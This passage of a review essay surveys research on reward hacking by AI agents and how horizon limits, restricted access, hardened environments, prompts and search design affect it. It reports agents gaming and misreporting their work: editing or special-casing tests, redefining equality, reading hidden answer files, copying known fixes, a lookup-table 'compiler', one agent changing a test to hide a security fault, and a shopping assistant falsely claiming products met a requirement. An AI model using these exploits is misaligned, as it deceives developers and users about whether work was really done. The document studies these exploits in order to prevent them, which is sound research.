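MONA has no effect on an exploit that a single action can carry out. In the coding environment, the agent could still have written a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. Most of the exploits in earlier sections also take only one action. If a step means a whole answer, a chatbot that writes one answer and receives one score already has a horizon of one step, yet its true reward can still fall as training continues. The model in *Steering RL Training* replaced the test function within a single answer, so treating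 each answer as a separate episode would have changed nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Smaller steps leave less room for an exploit within a single step, but they require more approvals, and the overseer has to anticipate more of the task at each one. They say the safe step for a very capable agent might be very short, though nobody knows how short.

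### Errors in the approval

The overseer can also be wrong, and training will then favour whatever the overseer overrates. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, before finding out whether the purchase was any good. Satisfaction rose throughout training, while the true value of the purchases fell until it was negative. In one case the assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when none of the available products did.

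Liang and colleagues then simulated the purchase and its result before asking for the rating. Ratings and true value now rose together, and the assistant admitted that no product met the requirement. This seems to contradict MONA's rule that the overseer must not see outcomes.

The loan environment shows why MONA has that rule. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from the agent's summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to influence the frozen copy. Training still used a one-step horizon, but the approval now contained the later reward that the short horizon was meant to exclude.

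The safer kind of feedback depends on whether the forecast or the outcome measure is flawed. In the shopping task, showing the outcome helped because it was a good measure of what the customer wanted and the customer's forecast was poor. In the loan task, including the outcome score in the approval restored the exploit because the score favoured discrimination. Farquhar and colleagues accept that showing outcomes can reduce one-step exploits such as flattery, but they expect it to encourage longer exploits in more capable systems.

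In the original grid experiments, the approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which a developer would not normally have. Heath replaced this policy with two simple classifiers learned from examples, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes.

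That result is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to hack. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might have learned the task, the exploit or neither.

### Good plans that nobody foresees

MONA's restriction against exploits the overseer can't understand also keeps the agent from learning good strategies the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little reason to learn it.

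How much a shorter horizon hurts performance therefore depends on how good the measured reward is. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, a shorter horizon would mostly make the agent weaker. In the coding environment, MONA lowered the measured reward but raised the true reward. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose exploits people might not recognise, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits they thought developers could usually detect and fix.

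### Planning with an inaccurate model

A shorter horizon can also help when the reward is correct. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studied agents that use data to estimate how their actions change the world, then plan with the estimated model. The experiments used 1,000 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions, and gave the agents between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behaviour.

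Jiang and colleagues evaluated the resulting plans with γ = 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps. But the agents did best when they planned with a much smaller γ, on average between about 0.4 and 0.65, or two to three steps. The best γ rose as the agents received more data. The same pattern appeared on RockSample, a standard planning problem, with a planner that samples possible sequences of future steps up to a set depth. The best depth increased as the number of sampled sequences rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

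A shorter planning horizon can help by reducing overfitting. If the discount factor γ is 0, the rewards are known and there are no ties, the only policy that can be optimal is to take the highest immediate reward in every situation. As γ increases, the best policy depends more on the estimated model, and errors in the model can make more policies look optimal. With ten situations and two actions, the number of such policies can rise from 1 to at least 256. Jiang and colleagues left open whether the number grows gradually or jumps, and *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that it seems to grow gradually.

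Jiang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss from planning with discount factor γ when the evaluation uses γ*:

R(γ\* − γ) / ((1 − γ\*)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, n is the number of observations of each action in each situation, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it disappears as γ approaches γ\*. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which shrinks with more data but grows quickly with γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this loss by at least 100. The limit is too loose for choosing a horizon in practice, because at γ = 0.9 the first term alone is 90R, and no policy can earn more than 100R.

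More recent systems that learn a model of their environment show the same effect. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of a trained agent on four simulated control tasks, and the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the agent's usual setting.

This resembles reward hacking because in both cases the agent chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, and a longer horizon gives it more ways to find a plan whose value is overestimated. But in Jiang's experiments, the recorded rewards were correct on average and the errors came from too little data, so more data made longer horizons safer. In Camera Dropbox, the agent that tried every horizon planned with exact knowledge of the grid, and the exploit earned the reward the agent expected, so a better model of the world would not have made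 that agent safer.

Jiang and colleagues could choose a nearly optimal horizon by planning with part of the data and checking the plan against the rest. This check doesn't catch reward hacking if the same faulty reward scores the held-out data, because blocking the camera would earn just as many points there.

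## Does restricting what an agent can do help?

MONA does not prevent one-step exploits. To stop them, a developer can remove the action they require by making a file read-only, cutting off internet access or giving the agent coarser controls. The agent may then solve the task honestly or use another exploit.

### Several limits in the same environments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) define optimisation power as the range of policies that an agent can effectively search. They varied it by changing the size of the neural network, the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Their agents drove cars in a traffic simulator, set restrictions in a simulated epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid and gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. Laidlaw and colleagues later used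 versions of the traffic, epidemic and insulin environments to test KL penalties.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for these environments and trained networks of different sizes on each.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward fell as networks grew | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
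| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. With four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size.

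The average-speed proxy shows how a sudden drop can happen. Suppose 20 human drivers are on a motorway and one computer-controlled car is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 90 km/h. If it stops on the slip road, the others travel at 100 km/h and the average is 95 km/h, but the stopped car's passengers never arrive. In the experiment, smaller networks merged and slightly slowed the other cars, while larger ones stopped and let the traffic pass. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks tightened restrictions before many people were visibly ill. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but the true reward also included a political penalty for acting without an obvious need.

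Such changes make it risky to judge a proxy by how weak agents behave. As long as every network merges, the trend in true reward reflects only how well they merge, so it can't be used to predict a strategy that none of them uses. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have been enough either, because it was strongly positive in most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, even for agents that ended up hacking.

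They also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far a policy's choices of action were from those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors in their main comparison failed on at least one of five tasks, where it gave a bad policy a higher score than an acceptable one less than 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

A smaller network is not always safer. When the Riverraid proxy penalised shooting, larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised the true reward, so limiting their size would have reduced performance. Some agents instead exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. In the insulin environment, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used so much extra insulin that the treatment cost more overall. This result depended on the prices Pan and colleagues assumed. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and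 $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units.

Pan and colleagues tested each of the other three limits in one environment:

- With more training steps in Riverraid, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. The proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, a fault that had caused no fall as networks grew.
- In the traffic simulator, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly the same but lowered the true reward.
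- In the epidemic, more testing of the population gave the agent better information. The proxy reward was again similar, and the true reward was slightly lower.

The traffic result is the most direct evidence here for restricting actions, since coarse controls preserved true reward with almost no loss of proxy reward. However, it comes from one network size, and as with the earlier limits, choosing the right setting requires some measure of the true reward.

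### Coding tasks with no honest solution

Coding agents have many more possible actions, and it can be hard to tell whether a program that passes its tests is a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. Any agent that passes has violated the specification, so the pass rate is also the exploit rate.

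ImpossibleBench altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, where agents write single functions, and SWE-bench, where they repair real software projects. In "one-off" tasks, one expected value in the tests is wrong. In "conflicting" tasks, the tests require two different results from the same input. Agents were told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. GPT-5 still cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

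The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, and some wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. Others redefined equality so that a value would count as equal to anything, or counted how often a function had run so that the same input could give different outputs. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder used test editing for more than 79 per cent of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix, with each method accounting for more than 14 per cent.

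Hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero, but agents then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored performance on those tasks and blocked test editing. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. Read-only access did not prevent the other three cheating methods, because an agent can use them in the program it is supposed to write.

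Making tests read-only helps less the more often agents switch to another way of cheating. Suppose an agent cheats on 50 per cent of tasks, and edits the tests in four fifths of those cases. If it never switches, read-only tests cut its exploit rate to 10 per cent. If it switches to another successful method half the time, the rate falls only to 30 per cent, and if it always does, the rate stays at 50 per cent.

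Zhong and colleagues also found that allowing several submissions instead of one, with feedback after each failure, raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent and cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 per cent. Going back to one submission would therefore prevent about an eighth of the cheating and lose about one in 28 honest passes. A fuller set of tools also raised both honest performance and cheating on SWE-bench tasks.

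### Changing the instructions

Some of the largest reductions in cheating in *ImpossibleBench* came from changing the prompt, without removing any of the agent's abilities. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under the worst prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest. All the prompts prohibited editing the tests, but the strictest also told the agent to stop if a test was wrong and not to tailor its code to pass. Under that prompt, o3 still cheated on 33 per cent of tasks, down from more than 85 per cent under the two loosest prompts. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting tasks only from 66 to 54 per cent.

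Letting agents end a task by asking for human intervention helped more there. GPT-5's exploit rate on those tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, with a relatively small loss in performance on the original tasks. It made much less difference to Opus 4.1. The option gives agents an acceptable way to stop when a task is impossible, where otherwise they would have to keep submitting until they passed.

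OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all these models, but instructions still have a large effect. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one-off LiveCodeBench tasks and let it edit the tests. Adding one sentence to the prompt telling it not to special-case tests cut its cheats from 22 to 1 in 60 tasks, with no measurable loss of honest passes. All the successful cheats in the baseline runs were special cases in the program, so read-only tests would probably have prevented few or none of them.

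However, an agent can follow the wording of an instruction and still hack. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gave agents terminal tasks in an environment with an admin folder that contained solution and test scripts. At the first of four prompt levels, GPT-5.6 hacked in 15.9 per cent of runs and GLM-5.2 in 25.0 per cent. At the fourth, which told agents not to read the folder's contents, the rates were 0 and 4.5 per cent. In one run at that level, GLM-5.2 executed the scripts, then reasoned that the rule might forbid only reading them. Removing the folder would have prevented the agent from either reading or running the scripts.

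The benchmark counts reading the tests as a hack, whereas *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does not. Hiding the tests would therefore lower the benchmark's exploit rate almost by definition, but it would lower the paper's rate only if agents also did less special-casing or editing.

### Newer models and frozen files

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested newer Claude models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated on 28 to 30 per cent of them, and Fable 5 on 18 per cent. The exact rates are uncertain because the changes meant to make tasks impossible broke the test files in 66 of the 348 conflicting tasks (*It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026). In some cases the file no longer compiled, so an agent that repaired it could be counted as cheating.

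Liang and colleagues also gave agents notes that the agents had written during earlier work. In that work, the program was correct and read-only, and the right repair was to update an outdated test. With these notes, Opus 4.8's exploit rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 29 to 74 per cent, while Fable 5's barely changed. The agents had the same permissions with and without the notes, so access alone does not determine how often an agent cheats.

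A second experiment shows how restricting the wrong file could backfire. The program was again read-only, but it now contained a fault, such as a function that gave unknown users administrator rights, and a correct test failed because of it. The agent could not repair the program, so the right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. Sonnet 5 instead changed the test to hide the fault in 3.2 per cent of runs without notes and 82.3 per cent with them. Liang and colleagues never allowed the agent to edit the faulty program, so the experiment does not measure how much the restriction contributed. Even so, a developer who makes a program read-only should also protect its tests, because if the program is faulty, the agent can pass only by changing them.

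### Hardening the environment

Developers can combine access limits with better checks, an approach often called hardening. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents realistic data and programming tasks that have honest solutions but contain shortcuts. As the first section reported, hardening removed most exploits with almost no loss of task success. Thaman also tested each of the four hardening measures alone.

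| Measure | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Protected grader and strict checks on output format | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Reduced file access limits the agent's workspace to the files it needs, which it can only read, and two folders where it can write. In one task, an agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead found the answers in a file that the grader used and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed the folder containing that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

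The table shows no sign that agents usually switched to another exploit when one was blocked. If they had, each measure alone would have done little, and most of the benefit would have appeared only with all four in place. But the individual reductions are 1.3, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points, which add up to 8.5, more than the 5.7 points that the measures achieved together. Several measures must therefore have blocked some of the same exploits, and this overlap could hide some switching.

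Exploits were more common when honest work was harder. Thaman made versions of the tasks with more data, misleading files and tighter time and memory limits, but with the same shortcuts. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from 0 to 1.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. An environment that looks safe on easy tasks may therefore need more protection on hard ones. Thaman also expects hardening to become less effective as models find subtler exploits, some of which the benchmark's detection rules might miss.

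### Keeping the answers out of reach

In many coding tasks, an agent has to fix a bug that people have already fixed. Developers usually build such a task by copying a project's full repository and resetting it to an earlier version. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that this can leave the later history, including the fix, inside the copy. The agent may also find the fix online.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for the coding company Cursor, Jain measured the effect of restricting what an agent can do. An auditing agent examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro and judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63 per cent of its successful attempts. Jain then deleted the repository's history and blocked internet access, except for downloads of software packages.

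| Model | Standard environment | Restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point. The standard score counted copied fixes as successes, so these drops may not mean that the restrictions hurt honest performance. If the audit is right, Opus 4.8 had looked up the answer on about 55 per cent of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points. Apparently it could still pass most of those tasks under the restrictions, either by solving them or by some route that remained open.

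Agents also exploit answers left in their environment during training. *Maco-RL* (2026) found that models retrieved fixes from the repository's history, copied code from a folder left over from building the software, and recovered functions from a duplicate source directory. The researchers removed these sources and restored protected test files before scoring.

Developers may not know every exploit in advance. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a separate agent to attack its training environments, and the agent found many exploits that earlier clean-up had missed. The developers tightened access and repeated the search until the agent could no longer succeed in any environment. A stronger agent, or the same one with more time, might still find others. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also audited its environments before training, yet merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

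*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) argues that tight permissions can make a task harder in uninteresting ways, since agents waste time working around them. It favours giving agents unrestricted access and keeping the answers out of the environment, for instance by copying in the tests just before they run.

Neither approach helps if the tests accept wrong programs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found incorrect repairs that pass the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 and 9 of 112 in DeepSWE. To submit such a repair, an agent needs only permission to edit the program, which it also needs for correct repairs, so fixing these cases requires better tests.

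### When a blocked agent finds another exploit

An agent is most likely to switch exploits when it has no honest way to succeed. The altered tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have no honest solution, so an agent that loses one way to cheat can pass only by finding another. In the log-search task, by contrast, o3's next option was an honest search that took only six more calls. Results from impossible tasks may therefore overstate how often agents would switch in ordinary work, although agents could switch nearly as often on very difficult tasks.

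Switching is also easier when a restriction blocks one form of an exploit but not its underlying mechanism. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models to find loopholes in simulated rules, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, while adding constraints to close the loopholes. When it extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five environments, most runs reached their highest scores early, but the models kept finding loopholes until the end. Many constraints prohibited a particular version of an exploit, and the models adapted to the new wording while using the same mechanism.

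## Do coding agents hack more when given more steps?

A coding agent usually edits a program, runs the tests, reads the results and tries again until its budget runs out. Each extra step gives it another chance to find a correct solution or a way round the tests. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions instead of one raised cheating only slightly. Agents that optimise software can run for a hundred steps or more, so extra steps could have a much larger effect on them.

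### A hundred steps on GPU kernels

Zhao and colleagues ran an early test of this, which they reprint in the appendix to SpecBench. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip. The agents used tree search, which keeps earlier versions of a program and branches from the promising ones. The proxy reward was the kernel's speed when it ran alone. The true reward, which the agents never saw, was the training speed of a whole neural network that used the kernel. A kernel counted as a hack if it ran faster alone but the network using it trained no faster or failed to run. For example, an agent could switch off the gradient calculations that training needs, or write a kernel that handles only a few data shapes.

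The reported figure rose from 26.4 per cent at step 10 to 57.8 per cent at step 100. It is unclear what the figure measures, because it is described as the percentage of reward hacking in the abstract but as the gap between success on the proxy and success on the real task in the results section. The two can differ. Suppose 60 of 100 kernels run faster in isolation and 20 of those also speed up training. The hacking rate is then 40 per cent. If another 5 kernels speed up training without running faster in isolation, the gap is 60 − 25, or 35 points.

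Neither reading of the 57.8 per cent figure fits easily with the rest of the study, in which the agent without safeguards hacked on 78.5 per cent of kernel tasks. If it is the hacking rate at step 100, it should be closer to 78.5 per cent. If it is a gap, about a fifth of the kernels must have sped up training without running faster on their own, which seems unlikely. The two figures may come from different sets of runs, so the rise is more informative than the exact percentages.

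Even a real rise in the hacking rate would not show that the later steps did harm. A kernel that is no faster at step 10 can't count as a hack. If by step 100 it runs twice as fast on its own but doesn't speed up training, it counts as one, although stopping at step 10 would not have produced a better kernel. Some kernels counted as hacks may also be legitimate. If an operation takes 2 per cent of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1 per cent, which timing noise could easily hide.

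In the same study, agents also reviewed their own history for signs of hacking. Reviews after a random 15 per cent of steps cut the hacking rate from 78.5 to 61.5 per cent. But the rate stayed at about 80 per cent with reviews after 10 or 20 per cent of steps, so chance may explain much of the improvement. On ten programming-contest problems, where the visible score covered only some of the test cases, hacking rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent when agents reviewed their history after each new best score.

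Changing how an agent searches may reduce hacking without shortening the search. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite another's code and keep the versions that did best on hidden data from other kinds of task. On a similar kernel test, the original agent hacked in 21 of 38 cases (55 per cent) and the final one in 12 (32 per cent). The original always built on the highest-scoring program so far. The final version kept several approaches going, and its prompts included a reminder that hidden data would determine the score. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which of these changes reduced hacking.

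### Searching for whole programs

In the main SpecBench experiments, agents wrote whole programs, with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined them. The agents, which included Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, worked under three search strategies:

- AIDE grows a tree of programs. At each step it picks a promising one and either drafts a new approach, fixes a bug or improves what is there.
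- Linear revises one program over and over and returns the last version.
- Autoresearch also follows a single chain, but returns the version with the best visible score.

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between visible and hidden pass rates at every step, for typical runs (the average of the middle half) and for bad ones (the 90th percentile). More search did not reliably close the gap. Codex and Claude Code started with fairly small typical gaps, which grew later in the search. Gaps at the 90th percentile persisted throughout and often widened.

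The typical gap stayed flatter under Autoresearch than under the other two strategies, but Autoresearch isn't a dependable safeguard, because it ended with the largest gap of the three when used with Codex. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. With Claude Code, all three strategies ended with gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points.

The gap can widen even as the program improves. If the visible pass rate rises from 40 to 100 per cent while the hidden pass rate rises from 35 to 70, the gap grows from 5 to 30 points, but the program passes twice as many hidden tests. Stopping early would then reduce both the gap and the true reward. A developer needs the hidden score at each step, as well as the gap, to find out whether limiting steps would help.

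The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length was only a rough predictor. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those with programs over 25,000 lines.

### The compiler that search threw away

In one AIDE run, Codex had to write a C compiler. At one point it produced a real 7,900-line compiler that handled about half the tests. Later in the search, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored their outputs in a table. The new "compiler" recognised each test program and wrote out the stored output.

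| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% |

AIDE chose the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. A tighter limit on steps would have preserved the real compiler only if it had stopped the search before the table appeared. At that point 47 per cent of the visible tests were still failing, so a developer would have had good reason to continue. Search has an advantage over training here because it can keep its earlier candidates, and rescoring them all on hidden tests would have recovered the real compiler without shortening the run.

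*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a similar loss in a much longer search. The programs had to decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory, but the evaluator did not check that they stayed within the limit. At iteration 1,073, the best program did not exploit the missing check. The search later discarded that program and, at iteration 1,264, arrived at one that did. The researchers reported the earlier program as their result.

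A developer might instead try to improve the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, some of them about as hard as the hidden ones. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help an agent that could build the right program but had no reason to, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for it. The database result is encouraging, but the hidden suite had only 11 tests, so the 26-point fall amounts to about three tests per run.

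### How much of the gap is cheating?

When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. In one database, the features for joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups each passed their own tests. A query that used all three failed because the grouping code could not find the columns that the join had added. That database passed every visible test and 35 per cent of the hidden ones.

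Code developed carefully under human supervision can still score lower on hidden tests than on visible ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler with continuous human guidance, using a standard suite of more than 900 test programs and without seeing SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The suite used in development contained only valid programs, so nobody had checked whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. Calling the 14.5-point gap hacking would be a stretch, because it reflects this omission in the tests.

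This comparison somewhat favours the supervised compiler, since half of the hidden tests came from the suite its developers had used. Still, AIDE's compilers had a median gap of 55 points. Some had a gap of zero, but only because they didn't work at all.

The SpecBench results therefore show that more steps often fail to turn a program that passes its tests into one that works. They are weaker evidence that more steps make agents cheat. Both SpecBench studies and the follow-up come from Weco AI, which makes AIDE, and several of the researchers helped create it. However, the findings do not consistently favour AIDE, and the lookup table came from an AIDE run.

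### Feedback loops without training

None of these searches changed the model's weights. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found that a model's writing can drift towards what a judge wrongly rewards, just from reading the judge's feedback. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both author and judge. Starting with 23 human-written college application essays, the judge scored each essay and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it, for five rounds. Three human annotators then rated each version using the same criteria.

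With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. Annotators saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. Their ratings for depth, detail and style stopped improving after one round or later fell. Stopping after one or two rounds would therefore have lost little quality.

Hiding the earlier rounds from the judge might have worked as well as limiting the number of rounds. When the same model scored each essay without that history, its ratings stayed close to the human ones. The inflation was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but was no longer statistically significant when one saw more than the other. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human ratings of its essays were still rising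 at the end, so stopping early could have meant somewhat worse essays.

They also describe a study from the same year by a different Pan and colleagues, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging. The tweets also became more toxic. Toxicity was a side effect that the score didn't measure, whereas in the essay experiment the judge and the annotators were meant to measure the same thing.

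Feedback loops can also revise the instructions a model works from. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes such loops, in which the exploited runs passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis suite. With the same instructions in a clean sandbox without tools, only 32 cases (68.1 per cent) passed. To work here, a limit on rounds has to end the loop before the exploit enters the instructions, because every later task will use them.

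Long sessions also give an agent time to discover an exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of all the earlier games. A hidden file contained the answer. The models often played several games before they first opened it, and after that they almost always hacked again. Ending the session sooner would have prevented some of the first hacks. Roth and colleagues call the behaviour addictive, but there are simpler explanations. The model remembers where the file is, and if it was willing to open it once, it is probably willing to do so again.

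### Searches that kept improving

In other experiments, long searches kept producing real gains when the agent had little opportunity to corrupt the score. In *AIRA2* (2026), Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues ran agents on 30 machine-learning competitions for up to three days. They compared agents that measured their own progress with agents whose programs were scored externally, on fixed data with hidden answers. The table gives the agents' average percentile rank against human competitors on separate test data.

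| Scoring during the search | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the agent itself | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| External and fixed | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Under self-scoring, the last two days brought no improvement, so a 24-hour limit would have saved computation without any loss. Under external scoring, the same limit would have lowered performance by about four points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the stall mainly to noise, because agents that chose their own data splits sometimes got lucky scores and then built on the wrong program. They also saw bugs that produced perfect scores. With external scoring, test performance kept rising even when the researchers picked the final program by the same score the search had optimised.

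More selection at each step can also bring real gains. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose four or eight actions at every turn of a terminal task, and a stronger model chose the one most likely to make genuine progress. The stronger model had no visible test score to maximise. Success rates rose by 5 to 10 per cent, and the agent followed the task's instructions better and repeated failed commands less often.

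Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) explain in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* why many steps can be safe. Their agents developed machine-learning models on eight datasets, sometimes over several hundred iterations. The agents saw a validation score after each attempt but never the validation data. Scores on separate hidden data followed the validation scores closely throughout, with no sign of overfitting.

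They then told the agent only whether each new model beat the best so far, and it did at least as well on the hidden data. This restriction also allows a guarantee. Suppose the agent submits T models and we look at the one that made the j-th improvement. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other j − 1 can fall among the remaining T − 1 submissions in

N = (T − 1)! / ((j − 1)! (T − j)!)

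ways. The agent's choices depend on the validation data only through this pattern, so at most N different models could have resulted. With n validation examples, the validation accuracy then differs from the true accuracy by at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

except with probability δ. Using 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and seven improvements, with a 5 per cent chance of failure shared equally among the seven, the limit for the last model is 4.7 percentage points. With 500 submissions, it is still only 6.0. Ten times as many steps therefore add little risk, because most of them tell the agent nothing except that an attempt failed.

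This guarantee covers accidental overfitting to a particular sample. It doesn't help when the visible score leaves out part of the job, as in SpecBench, or when the agent can get at the validation data by another route. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, validation scores were more than 10 per cent better than hidden scores at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Many of the agents had trained on the validation examples. Prasad and colleagues judged more than half of the runs in BaitBench to be hacks. Those agents also had access to the public test answers, although they were told to use them only through the evaluator. Bertran's agents were given a more aggressive prompt and, on several tasks, smaller or deliberately mislabelled datasets, so access to the data may not explain the whole difference.

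## Can a tighter budget or a weaker model make cheating more likely?

Extra steps give an agent more chances to find an exploit, but cutting them can leave too few to finish the task honestly. If the exploit takes fewer steps than the honest solution, a shrinking budget rules out the honest solution first. In the log-search task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a cap of five tool calls would have blocked the honest search, which took about eight, but still allowed o3's exploit, which took two.

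Suppose an agent faces ten programming problems whose honest solutions take 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 20,000 tokens. An exploit takes 1,000 tokens on every problem. The agent works honestly until it has 1,000 tokens left. If it still has no solution, it uses the exploit half the time and otherwise gives up.

| Budget per problem (tokens) | Solved honestly | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0% |
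| 1,000 | 0% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 40% |
| 11,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 21,000 | 100% | 0% |

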